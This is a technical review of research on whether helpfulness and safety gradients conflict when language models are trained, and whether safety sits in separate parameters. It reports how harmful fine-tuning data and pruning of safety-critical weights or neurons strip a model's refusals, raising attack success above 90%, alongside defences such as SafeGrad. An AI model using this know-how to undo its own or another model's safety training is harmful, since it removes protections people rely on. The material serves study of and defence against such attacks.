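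Response length affects which examples dominate the average gradient. In Bach and colleagues' data, the examples with the largest gradient norms had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, and those with the smallest norms had answers averaging 202 tokens. The first group's norms were about 12 times as large, so the average gradient of a batch that mixes both kinds mostly reflects the short answers. Model size may also matter, since *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) found much smaller cosines in larger models on the neurons that handle one rare task.

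The type of loss can change the cosine by a factor of 100. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Zhu and colleagues report cosines between tasks of about 0.1 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.001 for reinforcement learning. They point out that GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so any gradient component shared by all responses cancels. For example, if two responses have log-probability gradients $(5, 1)$ and $(5, -1)$ and advantages 1 and −1, the weighted sum is $(0, 2)$.

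However, the reported cosines compare log-probability gradients before they are weighted by the advantages. When a model samples its own responses, those gradients average to zero for every prompt, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. The gradients for two tasks would therefore look almost perpendicular even if their rewards pushed the model in opposite directions. This makes the cosine of 0.001 weak evidence that reinforcement learning causes less conflict.

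### How Adam changes the applied update

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, $m$ for the direction it receives and $v$ for the square of that direction. Ignoring a small constant, it changes the weight by $-\eta\, m/\sqrt{v}$. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) points out that either average can undo a direction chosen to avoid conflict.

Adam's average $m$ changes slowly. Suppose $m$ is $(3, 1)$ and a conflict-averse rule then produces $(1, 3)$, which improves both toy objectives. If Adam weights the new direction at 10%, $m$ becomes $(2.8, 1.2)$. Its inner product with the safety gradient is −1.6, so without any rescaling the step would still make the model less safe.

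Adam divides $m$, its running average of gradients, by $\sqrt{v}$, which changes the angles between vectors. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) shows that on the first step $m$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{v}$ equals the absolute value of each component, so the step keeps only the sign of each component. The gradients $(4, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.51, but Adam's first steps on them follow $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which are perpendicular.

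*MAdam* (Liu, Saluja and colleagues, 2026) shows when this rescaling can turn progress into harm. Let $P$ be the sum of the positive products of matching entries of $g_i$ and $d$, and let $N$ be the absolute value of the sum of the negative products. If $P$ is larger than $N$, objective $i$ improves without rescaling. Rescaling can cancel or reverse that improvement only if the largest divisor is at least $P/N$ times the smallest, and for any ratio that large, some set of divisors does so.

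For the toy safety gradient and PCGrad's update of $(2, 3)$, the coordinate products are −2 and 3, so the step reverses progress on safety if the second divisor is more than 1.5 times the first. With divisors of 1 and 4, the step becomes $(2, 0.75)$, and its inner product with the safety gradient falls from 1 to −1.25. If the cosine between $g_i$ and $d$ is $c$, the required ratio can be as low as $(1 + c)/(1 - c)$. This is 3 for a cosine of 0.5 but only 1.02 for a cosine of 0.01, so progress is easiest to reverse when the vectors are nearly perpendicular.

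Liu and colleagues note that Adam's divisors often differ by several orders of magnitude. But their condition shows only that some arrangement of divisors would reverse the progress, and Adam's actual divisors may not have that arrangement. *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (Varam and AlHajri, 2026) proposes an update rule that puts one main objective first. Its guarantee of progress on the other objectives applies only to the direction that the rule passes to the optimiser.

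### Reporting a cosine

A researcher who wants others to be able to interpret a cosine could proceed as follows:

1. State the loss, the stage of training, the batch size, typical response lengths and exactly which weights the cosine covers. Give values by layer as well as the total.
2. For each objective, draw many pairs of independent batches with no prompts in common. Compute the cosines within each objective and between the objectives.
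3. Report the raw means, the spread and the number of batches, then the corrected cosine. Resample the batches to get an interval that includes uncertainty in the within-objective cosines. If either of those is not clearly above zero, use larger batches before correcting.
4. Estimate each true gradient's squared length from the inner product of two independent batches. Compare the corrected cosine with $-|g_2|/|g_1|$, where $g_2$ is the shorter gradient, to see whether a plain joint step would harm that objective.
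5. Take the inner product of each objective's gradient, measured on a fresh batch, with the change that the optimiser actually makes to the weights, with its sign reversed. A negative value means that the step harms that objective to first order.

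## Whether the helpfulness and safety gradients of language models conflict

Few studies measure helpfulness and safety gradients directly while a language model trains on preferences. In the most direct one, the two gradients agreed for most of training. Most evidence of conflict is less direct and comes from reward models, preference labels and fine-tuning on harmful data.

### Gradients during reinforcement learning

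Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, trained Qwen3-4B for 100 steps on prompts from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, using one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmlessness. At each update they computed both gradients over all of the model's weights. When they simply added the gradients, the cosine between them was never negative, but its average fell from 0.69 in the first third of training to 0.62 in the second and 0.52 in the last.

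PCGrad changes gradients only when they conflict, so in this experiment it was the same algorithm as the plain sum. PCGrad's final scores were 5.21 for helpfulness and 6.71 for harmlessness, and the plain sum's were 5.19 and 6.70. These differences are well within the variation between runs.

Fang and colleagues' own rule, ORPG, reached 5.59 and 6.90. It acts mainly on gradients that agree, by reducing the influence of the longer one. In these runs, the gradients did conflict in 19% of updates during the last third of training. By then the model was earning higher rewards on both objectives than the plain-sum model, so it may have been approaching a real trade-off. The size of the gain needs replication because ORPG's helpfulness scores varied by only 0.0004 between runs, which is surprisingly little for models that sample their responses.

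The high cosines partly reflect how Fang and colleagues measured them, since both gradients came from the same responses. Let $s_j$ be the gradient of the log probability of response $j$, and $A_{ij}$ the advantage of that response under reward $i$. The policy gradient for reward $i$ is then roughly $\sum_j A_{ij} s_j$. If the vectors $s_j$ were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the two rewards' gradients would be

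$$\cos\phi = \frac{\sum_j A_{1j} A_{2j}}{\sqrt{\sum_j A_{1j}^2\, \sum_j A_{2j}^2}}$$

This is the correlation between the two sets of advantages. A cosine of 0.69 may therefore mainly reflect that the two scoring models tended to give high scores to the same responses. That is plausible on Alpaca, where few instructions call for a refusal.

Other prompts can produce the opposite pattern. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) took responses from a model trained for neither objective and counted how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. The reward models systematically disagreed on dialogue, and on summaries they agreed about half the time, as they would by chance. Li and colleagues also used prompts from a safety dataset in their single-reward runs, where training for safety alone sharply lowered helpfulness.

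### Harmful examples in fine-tuning data

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, studied companies that let customers fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own data. Some of that data may contain harmful answers. To protect the model, the company also trains it on a small set of harmful prompts paired with safe responses. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradient of the customer's data and the gradient of the safety data:

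| Harmful share of customer's data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

Only the value at 0% comes close to comparing helpfulness with safety, and it shows no conflict. Even there, the customer's data covers a single task, by default labelling the sentiment of a text, which is a narrow kind of helpfulness. At the other shares, the experiment has conflict built in, because some examples teach the model to give the kinds of answers that the safety examples teach it to withhold.

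Simple averaging accounts for much of the trend. If the harmless and harmful examples had perpendicular gradients of equal length, the gradient of an even mixture would have a cosine of $(0.02 - 0.16)/\sqrt{2} \approx -0.10$ with the safety gradient, close to the measured −0.09. Noise may have shrunk all of these values, but Yi and colleagues don't give the within-objective cosines needed to check.

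*NeuronGuard* (2026) also reports negative inner products between task and safety gradients in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. Random directions would conflict half the time, so this fraction is hard to interpret without a measure of how strong the conflict was.

#### SafeGrad's projection and safety loss

When the gradients conflict, SafeGrad uses the same one-sided projection as CORD, with safety as the protected objective. The developer can also change the weight on the safety gradient from its default of 1.

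SafeGrad also changes the safety loss. An ordinary fine-tuning loss raises the probability of the exact words in each safe response. SafeGrad instead uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $P_0$ is the original safety-trained model and $x$ is a prompt from the safety data. The loss penalises any departure from the original model's predictions on these prompts, so each example carries much more information about that model's behaviour.

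The main tests used Gemma-3-4B, 1,000 customer examples and 100 safety examples. Yi and colleagues compared SafeGrad with several other defences. SafeInstr mixes the safety examples into the customer's data. Lisa alternates between the two datasets and limits how far the weights move. PTST leaves out the safety instructions during fine-tuning and adds them when people use the model.

| Method | Harmful responses, 5% harmful data | Harmful responses, 25% harmful data | Average task accuracy |
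|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 44.5% | 94.1% |
| SafeInstr | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| PTST | 3.7% | 19.7% | 93.4% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

SafeGrad also kept harmful responses below 6% on average with Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy on mathematics problems was 66.2%, compared with 60.0% for fine-tuning without a defence.

#### Whether conflict explains the result

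Yi and colleagues attribute the failure of the earlier defences to gradient conflict. By the harm condition, when the cosine between the task and safety gradients is −0.16, an equally weighted joint step worsens safety only if the task gradient is more than 6.25 times as long as the safety gradient. At a cosine of −0.05, it must be more than 20 times as long.

They do not report the gradients' lengths, but such ratios are possible. A safety-trained model already refuses most harmful prompts, so its safety gradient may be short. With the KL loss, the safety gradient is exactly zero at the start because the model is identical to the original. The gradient is still very short just after that, so even a slightly negative cosine can meet the harm condition. The explanation is therefore plausible but untested. The model could also become less safe on new prompts while the loss on the safety examples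 stays low.

A comparison at 20% harmful data helps separate the effects of the projection and the KL loss. SafeInstr produced harmful responses 32.7% of the time. Projection with an ordinary safety loss reduced this to 11.7%, and projection with the KL loss reduced it to 4.4%. Projection appears to account for most of the improvement.

However, SafeInstr also gives safety only about a tenth as much weight as the customer's task, because it mixes 100 safety examples with 1,000 customer examples. SafeGrad draws a separate safety batch at every step and weights the two losses equally. Some of the 21-point difference may therefore come from SafeGrad's extra weight on safety. Running SafeGrad without the projection, once with each safety loss, would show how much the projection contributes.

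The choice of safety loss mattered most when safety data was scarce. With only 10 safety examples and 10% harmful data, projection with the ordinary loss left 31.5% of responses harmful, compared with 4.6% with the KL loss. Projection protects only the behavior that the safety gradient captures, and the ordinary loss on 10 refusals captures very little of a model's safety. However, the KL version's memory use multiplied by training time was nearly four times that of undefended fine-tuning, while the ordinary version's was only double.

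### Safety training and general ability

In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested how safety training affects general ability. They compared gradients for harmful prompts with those for questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. They then fine-tuned three models on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, with and without PCGrad.

On Llama 3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average safety score from 67 to 91 but lowered average ability from 66 to 37. PCGrad reached almost the same safety score, 90, and kept ability at 60. On Qwen2.5-7B, PCGrad kept ability at 74, compared with 50 for ordinary fine-tuning, but raised safety only to 77, compared with 89.

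This result is weaker evidence that conflict caused the lost ability than it looks, because PCGrad used gradients from 500 MMLU questions and ordinary fine-tuning had no such data. Mistral-7B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 47% before training to 53% with PCGrad, which suggests that the model learned from those questions. A fair control would add them to ordinary fine-tuning.

Much of the lost ability was in school mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen's accuracy on these problems from 91% to 24%, but lowered its accuracy on MMLU by less than one percentage point. In the examples that Cai and colleagues examined, the fine-tuned model wrote only an answer, without its working. The model may have learned from the training data to answer briefly, which could explain the drop without any conflict between safety and mathematics.

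### Reward models trained on both objectives

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, the dataset from Bai and colleagues' project. They trained each of six language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families on helpfulness alone, harmlessness alone, and both together, with three random seeds for each combination.

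They measured how much the mixed models kept of what the specialised models had learned. Let $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ be the sets of test items that the helpfulness, harmlessness and mixed models get right. Retention is

$$\frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}$$

Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks, which Tanwar and Atanasova take as a sign of substantial interference. But a retention of 1 would require the mixed model to get an item right whenever either specialist does, even by luck. The specialists often make opposite mistakes, so between them they get most items right on many tasks. Retention is then close to the mixed model's accuracy, which was about 50% on helpfulness tasks and 61% on harmlessness tasks.

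The accuracies themselves show much less interference. Averaged over the 17 helpfulness tasks, the mixed models scored about one percentage point below the helpfulness specialists. They scored about 10 points below the harmlessness specialists on the harmlessness tasks, but that average hides an important improvement. XSTest contains unsafe prompts that a model should refuse and safe prompts that resemble them:

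| Reward model | Accuracy when refusal is right | Accuracy when a reply is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

Each specialist favors either replies or refusals, almost regardless of the prompt. Joint training enabled the mixed models to distinguish many of the prompts, which neither specialist can do.

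Harmlessness training also raised accuracy on some helpfulness tasks. In one adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse response looks better on the surface, the harmlessness models scored 74% and the helpfulness models 23%. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model harder to deceive. A simpler possibility is that it teaches the model to prefer whichever response looks less helpful. This would explain why the harmlessness models scored only 18% on the easy part of AlpacaEval, another helpfulness test, where random choice would score 50%.

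#### Shared neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova then identified the 10% of neurons that were most active for each objective. Setting the harmlessness neurons to zero in the harmlessness models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. They conclude that these neurons inhibit the opposing objective. General damage to the models could also explain the result, because it tends to move a reward model's accuracy towards chance, which raises scores that were below 50%. The same intervention raised accuracy on AlpacaEval from 18% to 35% and lowered it on LLMBar from 74% to 62%.

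The evidence from neurons shared by the two specialists is stronger. About half of the neurons in the combined sets were shared, compared with 30% for a random selection matched by layer. Setting the shared neurons to zero in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons specific to either objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Part of this difference is due to size, because the shared group is about twice as large as each of the other two.

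Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether the shared neurons carried opposing information by copying the neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored a task +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average score on harmlessness tasks was −0.50, compared with 0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, so opposite and matching effects were about equally common. The two objectives therefore seem to use the same neurons in opposing ways, but they do so consistently only on harmlessness tasks.

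Opposing activations in trained reward models do not necessarily mean that gradients conflict during policy training. These reward models were also small, and larger models may have more capacity to represent the two objectives separately.

### What disagreement in preference data does

With DPO, it is possible to work out how disagreement between labels affects the gradients at the start of training. Suppose every pair of responses has a helpfulness label and a safety label. Let $a$ be the contribution to the average helpfulness gradient from pairs on which the labels agree, and $b$ the contribution from reversed pairs, on which they disagree. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so reversing a label only changes the sign of that pair's gradient. Therefore

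$$g_1 = a + b, \qquad g_2 = a - b, \qquad g_1 \cdot g_2 = |a|^2 - |b|^2$$

The gradients conflict when $b$ is longer than $a$. If the pairs' gradients are equally consistent within each group, this happens when more than half of all pairs are reversed. The toy gradients correspond to $a = (1.5, 0.5)$ and $b = (2.5, -0.5)$, so $\|a\|^2 - \|b\|^2 = 2.5 - 6.5 = -4$.

The sum of the gradients is $2a$, so with equal weights the reversed pairs cancel, and removing them leaves the direction of the first step unchanged. Later, if the policy starts to favour one response in a reversed pair, the two losses no longer cancel, and together they pull the policy back towards the reference model's relative preference. Filtering out the reversed pairs removes this restraint on training.

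Reward-consistency sampling does this kind of filtering. *STAGE* (2026) describes it as scoring responses on every objective and keeping a pair only if the winner is at least as good as the loser on all of them. The objectives then have identical gradients on each pair. But a response that wins on every objective is probably better by a wide margin, so any improvement from the filter may come partly from clearer examples. A useful control would match the filtered and unfiltered pairs on that margin.

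Strict filtering also becomes impractical with many objectives. If the winner under each objective were random and independent of the others, two objectives would agree on half of all pairs, but 15 would all agree on only one pair in 16,384. STAGE tried the strict filter with 15 objectives, sampling 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and got fewer than 2,000 training examples.

Studies disagree about whether conflicting preference pairs are harmful. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) varied their share in the training data and reported that they hinder DPO-based methods. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) suggests that informative conflicts can help. Its method chooses which pairs to label, and it tested the value of conflicting pairs with a variant that replaced them all with other pairs.

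Of the pairs the method chose, 50–60% were conflicting in PKU-SafeRLHF and 58–80% in HelpSteer, a dataset that rates qualities such as coherence and verbosity. The method tends to choose conflicting pairs, so they are probably less common in the full datasets. Still, the HelpSteer figure shows that qualities other than safety can also conflict often.

How two objectives interact can depend on the dataset. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models with DPO on one objective and then another, in both orders. On HH-RLHF, which has separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness, performance partly deteriorated. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness stayed stable. On UltraFeedback, which covers general response quality, training on one objective improved the other. The training was sequential, so the results are evidence about the data rather than about gradient conflict.

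### Prompts on which conflict is likely

The final layer of a language model gives one reason why conflict depends on the prompt. Let $h$ be the vector that enters this layer, which represents the text so far, and $e$ the difference between the predicted and target probabilities for the next token. The gradient for the layer's weight matrix is $e h^\top$, so for two examples

$$\cos\phi = \cos(e_1, e_2)\,\cos(h_1, h_2)$$

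Suppose one example trains the model to refuse and another trains it to answer fully, with a cosine of −0.8 between their errors. The gradients have a cosine of −0.72 if the two representations have a cosine of 0.9, but only −0.08 if the representations have a cosine of 0.1. Strong conflict in this layer therefore requires opposing targets on prompts that the model represents similarly.

Borderline prompts fit this description. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compared representations in three models and found that harmless prompts that models tend to refuse are represented more like malicious prompts than ordinary harmless prompts are. A question about how to kill a computer process should therefore be more likely to cause conflict than a request to summarise an article. The study did not measure gradients, and the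 formula covers only one layer, but this prediction is consistent with the agreement that Fang and colleagues found on general instructions.

Prompts that are clearly harmful can also cause the helpfulness and safety gradients to conflict, unless the helpfulness reward gives credit for safe replies that offer alternatives, as Yuan and colleagues' reward did.

If a batch contains mostly everyday instructions, its average helpfulness and safety gradients may have a positive cosine even though the objectives conflict on the few borderline or harmful prompts. PCGrad would then leave the update unchanged, and the model could still become more likely to refuse harmless requests or to answer dangerous ones. Measuring the cosine separately for everyday, borderline and harmful prompts would reveal the conflict.

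## Whether safety and usefulness sit in separate parameters

Two objectives can conflict only over weights that affect both. If the toy model's safety gradient were $(0, 1)$ instead of $(-1, 1)$, its inner product with the helpfulness gradient $(4, 0)$ would be zero. A joint step would then improve each objective as much, to first order, as a step on that objective alone. Many methods for protecting a model's safety or abilities assume that real models have roughly this kind of separation.

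Sharing weights makes conflict possible but does not guarantee it. The gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$ use the same two weights and agree.

### Three claims about separation

Researchers who describe safety as localised may mean any of these:

1. A small set of weights or neurons matters most for safety.
2. Those weights or neurons do not matter for usefulness.
3. Safety has its own linear subspace, or safety subspace. This is a small set of directions in weight space that carries changes in safety, and along which useful training hardly moves the weights.

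The first claim does not imply the second. A model has to understand a request before refusing or answering it, so damage to the neurons responsible for understanding would harm both.

The original toy pair shows that the first two claims together do not imply the third. The second weight affects safety but, to first order, not helpfulness. Safety also depends on the first weight, so a helpfulness step raises the safety loss even if the second weight is frozen.

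Safety can have its own subspace even when no weight affects safety alone. Suppose helpfulness depends only on the sum of two weights and safety only on their difference. Both weights affect both objectives, but the gradients are multiples of $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which are perpendicular.

### Safety-critical weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for separation in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored the importance of every weight in two Llama 2 chat models. One score, the weight multiplied by its gradient, estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. Another estimates how much the layer's output would change. They compared scores on refusals with scores on ordinary instructions to look for weights that mattered only for safety. They also looked for safety-critical ranks, which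 are directions in a layer's output.

The isolated regions made up about 3% of the weights and 2.5% of the ranks. Removing them raised attack success, the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse, from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the original model. Random guessing would score about 37.5%, so a model at 50% has lost about two-fifths of its advantage over guessing. In one rank-level result, safety and usefulness were easier to separate, with accuracy still at 58% and attack success at 71% under normal use.

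The same study contains evidence against the second claim. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores, including those that also mattered for usefulness, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Removing the single most important rank lowered it to 38%. The weights that matter most for safety are therefore also needed for general ability. The 3% is a less important group left after excluding those weights. Safety and usefulness overlapped less in the MLP layers than in the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

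Freezing two-thirds of the model's weights, chosen for their importance to safety, did little to preserve safety when the model was fine-tuned on 100 ordinary instructions. Fine-tuning raised attack success to 94% without the freeze and 89% with it. With 10 instructions, the same freeze lowered attack success from 53% to 23%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. The toy pair suggests a simpler possibility, that safety depended on the other weights all along.

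The safety measure was also narrow. It counted an attack as successful if the response lacked typical refusal wording, so even a garbled response could count as a success. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, accepts that some refusal behaviour is modular but warns that this does not mean that safety as a whole is an added filter.

### Safety neurons

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the MLP layers of three models with about seven billion parameters. They compared each neuron's activity before and after safety training and selected the 20,000 that changed most, which were 2.9% to 5.7% of the total, depending on the model. They then copied those neurons' activations from the safety-trained model into the earlier one as it generated text. This recovered over 90% of the safety improvement. Copying the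 same number of random neurons, matched by layer, had no effect.

The same neurons improved safety on several sets of adversarial prompts, and repeating the training with five random seeds produced lists of neurons that overlapped by more than 95%. This is strong evidence for the first claim, at least for the safety that this training added. The evidence concerns activations rather than weights, because the training method only rescaled the neurons' outputs.

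The evidence for the second claim was weaker. About 15,000 neurons were important for both safety and helpfulness. In Llama 2, copying their activations from a helpfulness-trained model into the safety-trained one raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 and its harm score by 9.7. Copying in the other direction lowered the helpfulness score by 3.5 and the harm score by 12.9. Chen and colleagues conclude that the alignment tax arises because the two objectives require the same neurons to activate differently. Tanwar and Atanasova later found a similar pattern in reward models.

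The neurons important for reasoning were much less similar to those for safety. Safety might therefore be fairly separate from mathematics but still share most of its neurons with helpfulness. Wei and colleagues' multiple-choice tests could miss this overlap, because they do not measure how well a model writes helpful answers.

Two studies interpret safety neurons differently. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) found that masking the safety neurons it identified harmed safety much more than masking random ones, and describes them as specialised for safety. The comparison is evidence that these neurons matter for safety, but they are specialised only if masking them also leaves other abilities intact. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that an MLP neuron cannot compare tokens. A safety neuron must therefore act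 on signals from earlier parts of the model, including those involved in understanding the request.

### Newer searches for a safety region

The strongest recent evidence for separation comes from *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which used optimisation to search for a small group of components responsible for safety. The group it found contains 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons. Removing this group raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 96.9% while preserving 92.1% of general ability. Keeping it fixed during helpfulness training retained 96.5% of the model's safety.

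The last result is hard to reconcile with Wei and colleagues' finding that freezing weights did not protect safety. The studies used different models and components, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. Yu and colleagues describe the safety components as structurally orthogonal to those for general ability, but the loss of 7.9% of that ability shows some dependence. In a separate experiment on backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger activates), their search penalised overlap with the rest of the model, so low overlap there is partly a product of the method.

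If safety has a fixed location in a model's parameters, different sets of harmful prompts should identify the same region. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* by running four existing methods on ten sets of prompts each. They measured overlap as the number of components in all ten resulting regions divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, though one method scored 0.01 on one model. They could not reproduce the published results for a fourth method, which looks for whole safety layers.

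Overlap across ten regions is a strict measure. Even if a true region existed and each set of prompts identified a random 95% of it and nothing else, the overlap would be only about 0.60. The moderate scores are therefore compatible with a fairly stable region.

Li and colleagues then removed the components that also mattered for ordinary requests, and the result is stronger evidence against separation. For one neuron-level method on Llama 2, the overlap between the ten regions fell from 0.62 to 0.16. Suppose the regions contained 100 neurons in total and had 62 in common. At least 55 of those 62 must also have mattered for ordinary requests for the overlap to fall that far. Most of the neurons common to all ten safety regions were therefore shared with usefulness. The method selects neurons that matter on every harmful prompt, so it may have found neurons that matter on almost any prompt.

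The remaining region also depended on the choice of prompts. Nine of the ten prompt sets came from one source. In a test on Llama 3, adding the tenth set, from a different source, last reduced the overlap by 23.7%, whereas adding one of the nine similar sets last reduced it by 3.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that safety may have no precise boundary, or that other neurons may take over when a region is frozen.

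### Testing for a safety subspace

Some researchers move directly from sparse components to a subspace. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026), for example, cites its assumption that safety is sparsely localised as a reason to expect safety updates to be low-dimensional. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the subspace claim on five Llama and Qwen models with about one to seven billion parameters. Their procedure was as follows:

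1. Subtract the base model's weights from those of the aligned model, the version trained to follow instructions and behave safely. This gives the alignment update, $\Delta_A = W_A - W_0$.
2. Apply singular value decomposition to each matrix in $\Delta_A$. This splits the change into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the change they account for. The top $k$ directions, the columns of a matrix $U_k$, form the candidate safety subspace.
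3. Fine-tune the aligned model on new data. Mathematics problems give a useful update and harmful answers give a harmful one.
4. Split each new update $\Delta_T$ into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it:

$$P_k = U_k U_k^\top, \qquad \Delta_{\text{parallel}} = P_k \Delta_T, \qquad \Delta_{\text{orthogonal}} = (I - P_k)\,\Delta_T$$

5. Add one of these parts to the aligned model's weights. Measure accuracy on school mathematics problems, and have GPT-4o-mini rate responses to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

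They also calculated how much of each update lay inside the subspace, using an energy-kept ratio:

$$\mathcal{E}_k = \frac{\|P_k \Delta_T\|^2}{\|\Delta_T\|^2}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. If the subspace is the single direction $(1, 0)$ and the update is $(3, 1)$, the parallel part is $(3, 0)$, the orthogonal part is $(0, 1)$ and the ratio is 9/10.

Models learn much besides safety from alignment training, so Ponkshe and colleagues built a second kind of subspace by training base models only on responses labelled safe. As controls, they used randomly chosen directions from the same decomposition and directions from a random matrix.

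#### Keeping the top directions

The energy an update kept rose in proportion to the number of directions it kept, whether top or random. This held for both useful and harmful updates, so neither was concentrated in the candidate subspace. But the top directions generally affected behaviour more for the same energy. The table shows the changes from the aligned model when the update kept a quarter of the directions, either the top ones or a random selection from the same decomposition, and when it was complete. Accuracy is in percentage points.

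| Model | Maths gain, top | Maths gain, random | Maths gain, full | Harm increase, top | Harm increase, random | Harm increase, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 3 | 23 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6 | 3 | 14 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3 | 2 | 11 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4 | 3 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 1.67 |

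Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike. They interpret this as a sign that any change to the weights along these directions has a large effect on behaviour. Results from the two smallest models support this conclusion well. In the three larger models, the top directions clearly strengthened harmful learning, but their advantage on mathematics was at most one percentage point, which could be noise. Safety and usefulness could therefore still be partly separate in the larger models.

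#### Removing the top directions

The next experiment used one dataset with 20% harmful examples and 80% mathematics problems. If the harmful part of the resulting update lay in the candidate subspace, removing that subspace should reduce harmfulness faster than it reduces mathematical ability.

Accuracy and harmfulness both declined as the orthogonal projection removed more directions. Removing the top directions lowered accuracy more sharply than removing random ones, but reduced harmfulness at a similar rate. Targeting the candidate subspace was therefore a worse way to filter the update than choosing directions at random.

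General damage to the model probably did not cause these results, because on two Qwen models, MMLU accuracy hardly changed under any of the projections, and the models refused only about 3–6% of harmless test prompts. The main findings also held when the smallest Llama model was safety-trained with DPO, and when the projection covered only one layer of a Qwen model at a time.

#### Comparing the updates directly

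A safety subspace might exist somewhere other than in the top directions of the alignment update. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different updates. Let the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ be the perpendicular unit directions that account for a chosen share of the energy in two updates, with $k_V$ and $k_W$ directions respectively. The overlap is

$$\text{MSO} = \frac{\|Q_V^\top Q_W\|^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

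The overlap is 0 if every direction in one subspace is perpendicular to every direction in the other, and 1 if the subspaces are identical. For random subspaces in $d$ dimensions, it averages $\max(k_V, k_W)/d$. This baseline matters because two planes at right angles in three dimensions have an overlap of 0.5, which is below the average of 0.67 for two random planes.

All pairs of updates overlapped more than random subspaces would. The alignment and harmful updates were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any model, as one would expect them to be if the two kinds of training acted on a common safety subspace in opposite directions. In the main comparison, the useful and harmful updates overlapped more than the alignment and harmful updates did. In the models trained only on safe responses, the useful and safety updates overlapped most.

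The useful and harmful updates in these comparisons started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, which could make them similar whatever the data. The overlap score ignores sign, so an update and its exact reverse score 1, and the score can show that two updates use the same directions but not whether they conflict.

The models trained only on safe responses are also a weak test, because at least two of them were not very safe. Llama 2 scored 3.54 for harmfulness after this training, compared with 4.27 for its base model and 1.74 for the aligned version. Since the training made the model only slightly safer, the resulting parameter update may mostly reflect learning to answer questions.

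### Whether the findings contradict each other

Wei and colleagues' removal experiment and Ponkshe and colleagues' projections test different claims. Removing a component can show that safety depends on it, but not that changes elsewhere leave safety unaffected. A small edit can therefore break safety more than usefulness even if no projection can filter the harm out of a training update. Both studies, including Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment, are evidence against the stronger view that safety can be isolated and left untouched during later training.

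Whether safety and usefulness sit in separate parameters may also depend on how developers train for safety. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the main directions of safety updates with those of the original weights. The similarity was typically below 0.1 with LoRA and above 0.4 with full fine-tuning, and LoRA preserved general ability much better.

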